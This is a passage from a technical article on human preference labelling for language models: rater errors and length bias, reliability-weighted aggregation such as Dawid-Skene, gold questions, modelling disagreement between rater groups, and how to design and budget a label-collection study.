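The long answer now wins, although only 17% of the labels are wrong, fewer than in the example with random errors. Majority voting among several raters doesn't solve the problem if they all make the same kind of mistake.

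Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for errors like these in Anthropic's 2022 data. They estimated which labels made a reward model worse at predicting a small set of trusted labels, which were chosen to expose a bias towards long or flattering answers. Human reviewers then examined 100 of the suspicious labels and judged 47 to be wrong. The method picked out the labels most likely to be mistakes, so this isn't the error rate for the whole dataset.

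Public voters also favour longer answers. Researchers can add a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula, and a positive value means longer answers win more often than the models' scores would predict. Zhao and colleagues report values of 0.14 for their own researchers, 0.25 for Chatbot Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, where the public compares models that search the web. Favouring a longer answer isn't necessarily an error, since some people want more detail.

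Citations are a better test, because an irrelevant citation doesn't help the reader. Search Arena's voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations (0.27) almost as much as those with supporting ones (0.29). The researchers in Zhao's study also favoured answers with supporting citations (0.16), but they disfavoured those with irrelevant or contradictory ones (−0.15). They had more relevant expertise than a general audience and were probably more likely to check the citations.

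## Estimating each rater's reliability and combining labels

The simplest remedy for unreliable labels is to ask several people about each pair of answers and go with the majority. Suppose three raters make their mistakes independently and each is right 84% of the time, as InstructGPT's raters may have been. The majority is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are:

0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16 ≈ 0.93

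Five such raters would reach about 97%.

Combining labels improves accuracy less when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose all raters get the same tenth of the comparisons wrong, and each rater is right 84% of the time overall. A majority vote of three raters is right only 89% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 90%.

### Why equal votes waste information

Giving each rater an equal vote also ignores differences in skill. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority vote of all three is right 86.8% of the time, so the best rater would do better alone.

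For independent raters choosing between two options, the best weight for someone with accuracy q is the logarithm of their odds of being right:

w = ln(q / (1 − q))

The 90% rater gets a weight of 2.20 and each 70% rater gets 0.85. When the first prefers A and the other two prefer B, A wins by 2.20 to 1.69. The probabilities give the same result. These votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if A is right and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if B is. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, A now has a 62% chance of being right. If a third 70% rater also preferred B, B would win by 2.54 to 2.20.

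A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, because the opposite of their choice is usually right.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

A company can't calculate these weights without knowing how accurate each rater is, and it can't measure accuracy without the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard way around this in 1979. Their algorithm starts with a rough guess at the answers and improves both estimates in turn:

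1. Guess the right label for each item, usually from the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the guesses, and record how often the rater gives each label when each label is right. The resulting table is the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use these matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing. An item with a 70% chance of being an A counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B.

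In step 3, the probability that label t is right is proportional to

πt × (the product of every rater's chance of giving the label they gave, if t is right)

where πt is the share of all items for which t is right.

A confusion matrix gives more information than a single accuracy score. Suppose that when A is better, a cautious rater answers "A" 50% of the time, "tie" 45% and "B" 5%, and that the percentages for "A" and "B" are swapped when B is better. This rater is right only half the time on these pairs, but is ten times as likely to answer "A" when A is better as when B is.

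The next example uses two labels and assumes that each rater makes mistakes equally often in both directions. Rosa, Sam and Tara each judge the same 4,000 comparisons. They all agree on 2,270. Rosa disagrees with the other two on 290, Sam on 450 and Tara on 990.

| | First estimate, from the majority | Second estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's accuracy | 92.8% | 92.5% | 95% |
| Sam's accuracy | 88.8% | 87.2% | 85% |
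| Tara's accuracy | 75.3% | 71.4% | 70% |
| Chance that Rosa is right when she is alone | 35% | 42% | 59% |

A majority vote would reject Rosa's label on all 290 comparisons, but the final estimate matches hers. Raters with true accuracies of 95%, 85% and 70% would produce these counts, so the algorithm recovers the correct accuracies without using any known answers.

It can do so only because it starts by assuming that the majority is usually right. Accuracies of 5%, 15% and 30%, with every label reversed, would fit the counts equally well.

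### Reliability in the Bradley-Terry model

Dawid-Skene needs several people to judge the same item. A leaderboard can do without that, because its raters judge the same models even when they ask different questions. Chen, Bennett, Collins-Thompson and Horvitz added a reliability parameter for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model in 2013. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give a Bayesian version, in which rater r judges properly with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin:

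P(r chooses A over B) = q × P(A over B) + (1 − q) / 2

P(A over B) is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. If it is 80%, a rater with a q of 0.6 will choose A 68% of the time, the same result as flipping 20% of the labels at random.

The fitting procedure resembles Dawid-Skene. It estimates how likely each vote is to be a real judgment, re-estimates the models' scores and the raters' reliability, and repeats. For a rater with a q of 0.8, a vote for a model with a 90% chance of winning has an 88% chance of being a real judgment. A vote for its opponent has a 44% chance, so it counts about half as much. This reduces the influence of unexpected votes, which can change a close ranking, though some of those votes are sincere.

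Aczel and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly resampling the raters and checking whether the top item matched the one in a reference ranking. The gain was largest when people compared compressed images. Among raters who had not passed checks of their eyesight and screens, the method picked the same top item as the reference in 61% of resamples, against 24% for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that treated all raters alike. Among raters who had passed, both methods did so about 99% of the time.

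The gains for language models were much smaller. On HUMAINE, the new method found the same leader in 985 of 1,000 resamples, compared with 974 for the simpler model. On MT-bench, each method found the same leader in every resample. HUMAINE's raters may already have been fairly reliable, leaving the method little to correct.

Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of ranking and paid for the image study. The reference rankings are not independent proof of quality. For HUMAINE, the reference was the project's own public leaderboard, so the test shows how consistently each method reproduces an existing ranking.

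### Training on reliability-weighted labels

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) applied Dawid-Skene to preference training, using real disagreements between people instead of adding artificial errors to clean labels. Its two datasets were MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 identified raters, some of them experts, and a set of 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters.

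HelpSteer2 used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater, as if the same person had given the third label on every item. It found that scoring patterns differed by position, but a reliability estimated this way may describe a mixture of people.

The method replaces the usual majority label with the Dawid-Skene label and drops tied comparisons. It also gives moderately more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. With the formula's scaling constant at 1, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

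The baseline gave every rater an equal vote. Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with direct preference optimisation and two variants, IPO and SimPO. They measured how often the trained models beat older GPT-4 models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use a language model as the judge.

The new method raised scores in 32 of the 36 comparisons with the baseline, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. When Llama was trained on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation, the method raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. Ten of the significant gains came with SimPO, which sometimes failed badly without the new method. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone cut Llama's raw AlpacaEval win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding the new method raised it to 25.6%, still below the rate before training, although the trained model scored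 higher than the original after a correction for answer length.

Better estimates of who is reliable may not explain the whole gain. On MultiPref, the method classed 29% of comparisons as ties and dropped them, up from 12%, and removing close comparisons could help by itself. When the researchers weighted votes equally but removed the comparisons raters felt least confident about, the Arena-Hard score rose to 45.2%, about half of the full gain. A stricter test would drop as many close comparisons as the new method does, but use equally weighted votes to choose them.

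The new labels mattered more than the weights. The Arena-Hard score was still 45.4% with the new labels and no weights, but 42.5%, slightly below the baseline, with the weights and equal-vote labels. The benchmarks can't show whether the trained models represent the 227 raters any better, because a language model judged the responses.

### Gold questions as a check and an incentive

Gold questions measure a rater's accuracy without relying on the majority's answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend using between a few tens and about a hundred, and warn that too few can leave the system open to cheating. A small set also gives an imprecise estimate. For a rater who answers 90% of gold questions correctly, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points after 20 questions and 6 after 100.

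A good gold question has an indisputable answer and looks like any other item. If people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer could come from a careful rater. If the question stands out, raters can concentrate on it and guess on the rest.

Liu, Cai and colleagues found candidates by using a reward model to predict the preference for every pair and picking the pairs with predictions furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets, the model's predictions matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. The researchers suggest that experts then check the candidates.

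This procedure can pass an old bias on to new raters. A reward model trained on ratings from people who favour long answers may make its most confident predictions when one answer is much longer than the other. Raters who prefer short answers would then score poorly on the resulting gold questions.

In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, the researchers compared their realistic gold questions with obvious checks that told participants which option to select. For each type, they compared the accuracy on ordinary items of people who got every check right and people who missed at least one. The gap was larger with the gold questions, so these were better at identifying careless raters. But the experiment measured accuracy against the dataset's existing labels, so some "careless" raters may only have had unusual preferences.

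#### Why undisputed answers are scarce

Most preference data offers few good gold questions. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that most comparisons in three of four datasets were close calls. For those three, they calculated that an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 of a rater's labels to tell reliably whether the rater was fully attentive. The fourth dataset, with clearer preferences, needed far fewer. These figures assume the best case, in which the check can use the true share of people who prefer each answer. Even then, a weekly check on a rater who labels 1,000 items a week could take hundreds of inspections.

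Suppose each item has one answer that careful raters and the expert each independently prefer 70% of the time. A rater who pays attention to 95% of items and guesses on the rest will agree with the expert 57.6% of the time. One who pays attention to only 80% will agree 56.4% of the time, so the two raters are almost impossible to tell apart.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose giving raters the same items again instead. If a careful rater changes their mind 5% of the time, the two raters would repeat their labels 93% and 86% of the time, a much clearer difference. But someone who always picks the longer answer without reading would repeat every label and pass.

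#### Paying for accuracy

Gold questions can also determine pay. In the simplest scheme, everyone gets a base wage, and those who pass a test get a bonus. The two papers treat this as a game in which the company sets the rules and raters decide how hard to work. More questions make the test more accurate, but raters can respond by relaxing until they are only just likely to pass. The company's loss compared with observing effort directly therefore shrinks slowly, in proportion to

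1 / √(n log n)

where n is the number of questions. Going from 25 to 100 questions reduces the loss by about 58%. If pay instead rises steadily with the score, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the same change reduces it by 75%. These are theoretical rates for large n, and they assume that raters understand the scheme and respond to it rationally.

A bonus for matching an answer also gives raters a reason to predict that answer. This encourages them to check the facts on factual questions, but on questions of taste they may report what they think the company likes instead of their own preferences.

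### When a consistent minority looks unreliable

Reliability estimates go wrong when most raters share a bias, because they treat agreement with the consensus as evidence of quality. In the image study by Aczel and colleagues, raters' estimated quality rose with their agreement with the final ranking (the correlation was 0.72 among unscreened raters). Some unscreened raters agreed with the ranking less than half the time, and the model reduced their influence whether they had misunderstood the task or had different tastes.

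Suppose five raters judge 100 comparisons. In 60, one answer is plainly better. In the other 40, both answers are correct, but one is short and one is long. Three raters prefer long answers and two prefer short ones. All five follow their own judgment 95% of the time.

The consensus favours the long answer in nearly all of the 40 disputed comparisons. If the algorithm takes that as the truth, the first three raters appear 95% accurate, and the two who prefer short answers appear 59% accurate:

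0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 5% = 59%

Each member of the majority gets a weight of 2.94 and each member of the minority gets 0.36, a ratio of about eight to one, even though the two groups were equally accurate on the 60 comparisons that had a right answer. The low weights would also discard some of the minority's good judgment about facts.

The new weights also distort the labels when different people judge each item. Suppose a large pool has the same split, with 60% of raters preferring long answers and 40% preferring short ones. About 35% of random groups of three will include at least two raters who prefer short answers, so equal votes would favour the short answer in about 35% of disputed comparisons. With the new weights, one person who prefers long answers outvotes two who prefer short ones, so the short answer wins only when all three prefer it, which happens about 6% of the time.

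The same thing can happen with facts. If most raters miss a false claim, the one who checks it looks unreliable. Gold questions can help if someone with the right expertise wrote them, because they supply a standard other than the majority.

### What anonymous labels can't reveal

With one label per item and no record of who gave it, a company can't even begin to estimate reliability. More anonymous labels on the same item would not solve the problem. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that forced choices from anonymous raters reveal only the average preference. An even split between two answers could come from any of three situations:

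| What is really happening | Forced choice | Same rater asked twice | With a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans neither way and picks at random | 50–50 | Changes half the time | Nobody uses it |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50–50 | Never changes | Nobody uses it |
| Nobody has a preference, so all toss a coin when forced | 50–50 | Changes half the time | Everybody uses it |

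A company might average out the noise in the first case, adapt to different users in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

The proof describes each comparison with three numbers. The average preference, μ, is the share choosing A minus the share choosing B. Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance between people in how strongly they lean towards one answer. The share of responses with no real preference is α. Anonymous choices fix μ but leave every combination of the other two that satisfies

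α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If 70% of people choose A, then μ is 0.4. Anywhere from 0% to 60% of the responses could be random 50/50 choices.

Repeated labels from the same people reveal τ, because

disagreement between raters − disagreement with oneself = τ / 2

For the researchers in Zhao's study, the two rates were 18% and 6%. If we treat their verdicts as two-way choices, about a third of the disagreement came from inconsistency and two-thirds from lasting differences. A "no preference" option reveals α. Only the two together separate all three situations.

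The result holds only if people's underlying preferences stay the same between the two labels and the second label doesn't depend on memory of the first. People without a preference must also choose each answer equally often when forced to pick. If they tend to pick the one on the left, we can learn even less from the choices.

Estimating τ for a single comparison takes a lot of data. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels per comparison and up to 64 repeats. A company would probably have to pool similar comparisons and assume that people disagree about them for the same reasons. The experiments used only artificial data built to match the theory. Even a reliable estimate of τ would not show whether a lasting disagreement reflects different values or different readings of the instructions.

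### Why a third option helps

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that researchers can't learn the mix of tastes in a population from one pairwise choice per person, however many people take part, but they can if each person picks the best of three answers.

Suppose raters choose among a short, a medium and a long answer. Half strongly prefer shorter answers, and half strongly prefer longer ones. With scores of 2, 0 and −2 for one group and −2, 0 and 2 for the other, the three answers would get about 44%, 12% and 44% of the choices. If nobody cared about length, each answer would get a third, so the medium answer's low share reveals the split.

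The proof assumes that a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and politeness. The answers must vary enough in those features, extreme tastes must be rare, and people's tastes must be independent of which prompts and answers they see. Arena doesn't meet the last condition, since visitors write their own prompts. The proof concerns an unlimited number of people, so it doesn't show how many a company would need.

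Many varied pairwise choices from the same person can reveal that person's tastes too, but the number required grows with the number of features.

### Modelling groups instead of one truth

If people have lasting differences, a company can model groups of raters instead of looking for a single right label. Chidambaram and colleagues propose a method called EM-DPO, which discovers the groups from the choices themselves. It follows the same back-and-forth pattern as Dawid-Skene:

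1. Start with several copies of a language model, one for each supposed group.
2. For each rater, calculate how well each copy predicts all of that rater's choices, and turn this into a probability of belonging to each group.
3. Train every copy on all the choices, giving each choice a weight equal to the rater's probability of belonging to that copy's group.
4. Update the sizes of the groups and repeat.

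Suppose raters fall into two groups of equal size, one that picks the shorter answer 75% of the time and one that picks it 25% of the time. A rater who picks the shorter answer in a single comparison has a 75% chance of belonging to the first group. If the rater picks it in six of eight comparisons, the chance is about 99%. The method therefore requires a record of which labels came from the same person, but not the person's age or country. PRISM and Community Alignment may have enough comparisons per person to identify broad groups.

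So far the evidence comes from simulated raters. One test used polling data to simulate 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each with 32 answers. EM-DPO separated preferred answers from rejected ones by a wider margin than a single model did. But it picked the preferred answer more often for only two of the four countries, and by at most three percentage points.

In a harder test, each simulated person made only one choice, and two of the three personality types were exact opposites. When people chose between two options, the method correctly predicted the choices of the opposite types 52% and 55% of the time. When they chose among three, it reached 58% for both. Models given everyone's type reached 76% and 77%, so the third option recovered only part of the missing information.

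EM-DPO also requires someone to choose the number of groups, though people's tastes may not fall into distinct groups. Its results can depend on the starting point.

A company that wants one model for everyone then has to combine the groups. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how ordinary training can miss the best compromise. In their example, three equally large groups score summaries of different lengths:

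| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average score, but standard direct preference optimisation would rank them first because they win 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative. The choices record which summary won each comparison but lose much of the information about how strongly people felt.

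No method can in general recover the average scores from anonymous choices. Knowing that two labels came from the same person allows a partial correction. When more is known about the raters, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the models' scores and relabeling the data with the average. This uses all the labels, but the company has to train and store several reward models.

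### When to look for a single answer

Dawid-Skene and gold questions suit judgments that have a right answer, such as whether a name is correct or a piece of code meets its specification. They also suit rule-based judgments, such as whether an answer breaks a written policy, if the policy is clear. For both kinds of judgment, the company wants to remove disagreement, and an expert can settle a sample of cases to check that the majority isn't wrong.

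For humour, tone or contested values, a low reliability score may only mean that the rater belongs to a minority. The company should keep raters' identities, let them say they have no preference, and ask some of them the same questions again. If the disagreement lasts, the company can model the groups or at least preserve the share of people on each side. Reliability weights could also shrink a group that census weights had just restored to its proper size.

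Many comparisons involve both fact and taste, since one answer may be more accurate and the other more pleasant to read. A company could use factual gold questions to find out who reads carefully, exclude people who clearly don't, and give everyone else an equal vote on matters of taste. In the example with five raters, all five would pass, and the two who prefer short answers would keep their full votes.

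Shirali and colleagues accept that a single model may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Where a model has to serve groups with different values, they describe the choice of how to combine those groups as a social and policy question. Averaging favours the larger group. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest loss any group has compared with a model trained for it alone, which protects small groups but can give a few people with unusual tastes a lot of influence.

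## Which controls from crowd experiments work for preference data

Researchers who run crowd experiments and companies that collect preference labels both have to deal with uneven recruitment and returning workers. But a company may also want experienced raters, or a pool that resembles a wider population. For that reason, some of the controls that Ramírez and colleagues used carry over better than others:

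| Control | Purpose in a crowd experiment | Use with preference data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Makes groups comparable | Randomise model pairs and left-right positions | Works unaltered, but can't make volunteers representative |
| Blocking returning workers | Limits practice and crossing between conditions | Block only in one-off comparisons by lay users; otherwise cap labels per rater and keep recruiting newcomers | Fails for a trained pool |
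| Country quotas | Balances countries across conditions | Set quotas of labels for groups whose preferences may differ | Works in a changed form |
| Spreading work over time | Balances hours and days across conditions | Also mix the models within each session | Works in a changed form |
| Gold questions | Catches careless workers | Use only questions with undisputed answers | Works in a changed form |
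| Several labels per item | Reduces errors | Use to study disagreement, and sometimes for training | Usually wasteful for ranking models |

### Random assignment and the choice of pairs

In the highlighting experiment, the software assigned people to conditions. In a preference comparison, every rater sees two answers, so the software randomises which models the answers come from and which answer goes on the left. If people choose the left answer 52% of the time when both are equally good, a model that always appeared on the left would gain 14 points on Arena's scale. Randomising the positions cancels this advantage.

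A company controls the queue of comparisons, so it can easily decide which ones each rater sees. Researchers often publish each condition as a separate task, and Ramírez and colleagues warn that workers may then choose the conditions they like. A single queue prevents this unless raters can skip items. If people who dislike long answers skip pairs that contain one, a wordy model will look more popular than it is. The company should therefore record skips and check whether raters skip pairs with some models more often than others.

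A platform can also choose pairs adaptively, based on earlier labels, which can save money in training. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found better results from labeling pairs with similar predicted rewards and spending more of the budget in early rounds. However, a synthetic judge supplied the labels, and the study assumed that every pair cost the same to label. People may take longer to judge close pairs, which would reduce the saving.

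Choosing prompts adaptively can make an evaluation favor the wrong model. Suppose model B is clearly better on 40% of prompts, where model A wins only 5% of comparisons, and the two models are close on the other 60%, where A wins 55%. A's overall win rate is 35%. If the company sends raters only the close prompts, A appears to win 55% of the time.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to combining human labels with an AI judge's, recommends choosing the items for human labelling completely at random. If the same items appear in every condition, people should label each chosen item in every condition. A company can still oversample prompts on which the models are closely matched if it weights each label by the inverse of the prompt's chance of appearing, as Arena does for pairs of models. Every prompt must have some chance of appearing, because weighting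 can't replace labels that nobody collected.

Ramírez and colleagues suggest ending data collection when another round would probably not change the estimate. But a company that stops as soon as one model is significantly ahead will declare a winner too often. If it checks five times at even intervals, using the usual 5% threshold, it will declare a winner between two equally good models about 14% of the time. The company should fix the number of labels in advance or use a stricter threshold at each check.

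### Caps and newcomers instead of a ban

Blocking returning raters works for questions like which of two chatbots ordinary people prefer at first sight, because raters need no training and each can make just one or a few comparisons. If a company has paid to train its raters, blocking them from returning would waste that training. It might not stop standards from rising either, since newcomers to Arena also became harsher over time.

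A cap on the number of labels each rater can supply limits both how much practice they get and how much they influence the data. In the earlier hypothetical pool, 20 people supply 80% of the labels and another 100 supply the rest. If nobody may supply more than 1%, the 20 busiest people's share falls to 20%. The other 100 then have to do four times as much work, or the company has to recruit more people.

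The evidence for equal workloads is mixed. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. Three raters had judged each translation, so they could simulate many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They measured how often every significant difference between systems in one simulated study pointed the same way in another.

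Equal workloads made the rankings more stable for English–German translation but less stable for English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to excessive noise in judgments of individual documents, so they still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training. A company also needs more than stable rankings, because a few prolific raters could produce the same ranking every time and still have unusual tastes.

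The lowest workable cap on items per rater depends on the purpose. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses comparisons grouped by rater to learn how strong preferences are. When it tested smaller training sets, it kept or dropped all of a rater's comparisons together, because one or two per person would have been too few. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for checking whether an AI judge can replace human raters, can work with far fewer labels per person. In simulations, its results hardly changed whether each person labelled one item or all of them.

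Regularly replacing some raters with newcomers keeps the pool's average experience from rising. If each rater stays for four months and a quarter of the pool changes every month, the average at the start of any month is 1.5 months. In a fixed pool, it would reach 11 months by the start of the twelfth month. This also lets the company compare new and experienced raters on the same date, although a difference could still come from who joined and who stayed rather than from experience.

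### Quotas and schedules

On Figure Eight, country quotas mattered mainly because workers from different countries could otherwise fill different experimental conditions. Randomising the model pairs already prevents that, so in preference collection quotas instead serve to make the rater pool resemble the target population. They should apply to labels as well as raters, because a group with the right number of raters can still produce most of the labels.

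Quotas should cover groups whose preferences might differ. Based on HUMAINE's results, age is a better candidate than country alone. If the company can fill its quotas, it avoids much of the precision loss that weighting causes. In the earlier age example, a sample recruited in the right proportions would have had nearly twice the effective sample size of the weighted one. Like weights, quotas can't correct for who chooses to sign up.

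Spreading collection over different hours and days also works for preference data. It lets people with different jobs and time zones take part and reduces the influence of any one unusual day. But a longer collection period also gives raters' standards more time to change, so the company needs to mix the models throughout.

### Why the models should share every session

Suppose a company asks the same raters whether answers from two models are good enough. Model B is 2 points better than model A at any given time, but the raters become 6 points stricter between week 1 and week 4:

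| Share of answers accepted | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 74% |
| Model B | 82% | 76% |

If the company tests A in week 1 and B in week 4, A scores 80% and B scores 76%, so A appears 4 points better. The company can't tell from these two figures whether the answers got worse or the raters got stricter. If half of each week's items come from each model, A averages 77% and B 79%, which correctly puts B 2 points ahead. Shuffling the models within each session also stops fatigue from affecting one more than the other.

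Sometimes B doesn't exist until week 4. The company should then have raters judge A again that week, or compare the two models directly.

Riley and colleagues found strong evidence for having the same rater judge every system's output for a given input. This roughly doubled the stability of the English–German rankings compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater one translation from every system, but possibly of different documents, generally helped less. In a pairwise comparison, the same rater already judges both models' outputs for the same input. With more than two models, each rater should also see outputs from every model about equally often.

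Where raters score single answers, a company can rescale each person's scores to the same average and spread. This made the translation rankings more stable, particularly when the researchers had not grouped the items. But rescaling can't replace giving each rater a mix of models. If one rater saw only model A and another only model B, rescaling would give both models the same average however different they were.

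Interleaving also can't correct for a change in raters' taste. In the earlier example, where raters came to prefer concise answers as they gained experience, an equal mix of new and experienced raters would produce a tie that describes neither group. The company should report each group's result separately.

### A second label or a new item

With money for 3,000 labels, a company could ask one person about each of 3,000 prompts or three people about each of 1,000. To estimate which model wins more often, it should usually choose more prompts. Labels on the same prompt tend to agree, so, like repeated labels from one rater, they add less information than independent labels. If their correlation is 0.3, the design effect for three labels per prompt is 1.6, and the 3,000 labels give only as much information as 1,875 labels on separate prompts.

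Dorner and Hardt's *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves a similar result for comparing the accuracy of two classifiers, such as two reward models that predict people's choices. With a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings for smaller samples, and single labels were consistently best.

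Averaging over more items reduces noise faster than cleaner labels strengthen the signal. If each label is correct with probability q, the better classifier's expected lead is proportional to 2q − 1. Taking the majority of three labels raises q from 0.84 to 0.93, which increases the expected lead by 27%. Labeling three times as many items once each uses the same number of labels and improves the signal-to-noise ratio by √3, or 73%. Asking for a third label only when the first two disagree would take about 2.3 labels per item, but labeling 2.3 times as many items once each would still improve the ratio more, by about 51%.

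The theorem can fail when labels are less accurate on the items that the better model gets right. Suppose two reward models disagree on 100 comparisons. The better model is right on 60 hard ones, where 60% of labels are correct, and the worse model is right on 40 easy ones, where 90% are correct. With one label per comparison, the better model matches only 40 of the 100 labels. Collecting more comparisons of this kind would make the company more confident that the worse model is better. With 25 independent labels per comparison, the better model would match the majority label on about 51 of the 100.

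Expensive items are another exception. If a new item costs c₁ and a label costs c₂, the most economical number of labels per item for estimating a win rate is about

√((c₁ / c₂) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between labels on the same item. With ρ at 0.3 and items that cost twice as much as labels, this gives 2.2. A company that pays experts to write its prompts might therefore want two labels on each. Riley and colleagues, who assumed a fixed number of ratings, found that single ratings of more documents gave more stable rankings than double ratings of half as many.

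#### When disagreement is what matters

A company that wants to know how opinions on an item vary needs several people to rate it. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated ratings based on five sets of labels, including judgments of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. They varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500, then tested how reliably each combination distinguished two models.

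Measures of the full range of responses worked better with more ratings per item. For every dataset, at least one measure gave reliable results with no more than 1,000 ratings in total, almost always with more than ten per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, but that adding items generally helps more than adding raters when only the majority verdict matters. An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same budget.

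These results don't contradict Dorner and Hardt, who assume that the majority label is the right one. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also treats the best allocation as dependent on the objective. Pandita and colleagues' simulations may also exaggerate the benefit of many raters. They gave each model as many responses per item as there were ratings, so part of the gain could come from sampling the models more often. A test with one saved answer per model might gain less from adding raters.

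#### The choice in training

For training, the evidence is mixed on whether to relabel old examples or label new ones. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained classifiers on poker hands and on handwritten digits with deliberately added errors. As the errors became more common, relabelling old examples became more valuable than labelling new ones. But Dorner and Hardt cite a study by Chen, Yu and Bowman that found the opposite when fine-tuning language models with realistic error rates.

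A company that collects several labels also has to decide how to use them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes majority voting as standard for reward models. According to research that Dorner and Hardt review, training on the separate labels can work better when disagreement is common, while a majority vote can be safer if the model's assumptions are wrong.

Adding unchecked labels may achieve little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that 12 million uncurated preference pairs barely improved a reward model, whereas pairs curated by people and AI improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The result supports careful data selection, but because fewer than 20 annotators took part, it is little evidence of whose preferences the model learned.

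A reasonable default for training is to collect one label on most items and a second label on a random sample. If the second labels reveal many errors, the company can use a small training run to compare the benefit of relabelling with that of labelling new items.

### A worked collection plan

Suppose a company wants to know which of two models, A and B, adults in one country prefer. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53%, a lead of about 21 points on Arena's scale. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of independent comparisons it needs is

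((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.53 × 0.47)) / 0.03)² ≈ 2,180

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With an assumed correlation of 0.05 between one person's choices, the design effect increases this total as each rater does more:

| Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,180 | 2,180 |
| 20 | 4,250 | 212 |
| 100 | 12,960 | 130 |

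Going from 20 to 100 comparisons per rater triples the total number of comparisons but reduces the number of raters by only 82. The company would need at least 109 raters no matter how many comparisons each one made. The correlation between a rater's judgments is a guess, and it could be higher than on Arena because each rater judges the same two models every time. At 20 comparisons per rater, the company would need about 2,600 comparisons in total if the correlation were 0.01 and 6,300 if it were 0.10, so it should first estimate the correlation in a pilot.

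*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of a label at $0.10 to $0.70. At $0.70 per label, having each rater do 100 comparisons instead of 20 would save money only if recruiting and training a rater cost more than about $74. The formula for labels per item also works for labels per rater, and it gives about 23 comparisons per rater if each new rater costs $20, so 20 is a sensible cap.

About 10% of comparisons may end in ties, which would leave 18 usable ones per person. The company would then need 224 raters. It recruits 240 to allow for exclusions, with quotas of 72 people aged 18–34, 84 aged 35–54 and 84 aged 55 or over to match the population shares in the earlier example.

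Within each age group, it randomly assigns half the raters to start in week 1 and half in week 4. Everyone does two sessions three weeks apart, at varied times of day, and each session has 15 items in random order:

| Item | First session | Second session | Total for 240 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New comparison of A and B | 11 | 9 | 4,800 |
| Hidden repeat | 0 | 2 | 480 |
| Fixed reference pair | 2 | 2 | 960 |
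| Gold question | 2 | 2 | 960 |

Each new comparison uses a different prompt, drawn at random from the kinds of request the company cares about. The models swap sides at random. In week 4, half the raters are new and half are returning, so the company can test whether experience changes which model raters prefer. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about five percentage points. Thirty items is too little practice for the test to show anything about raters who have worked for months.

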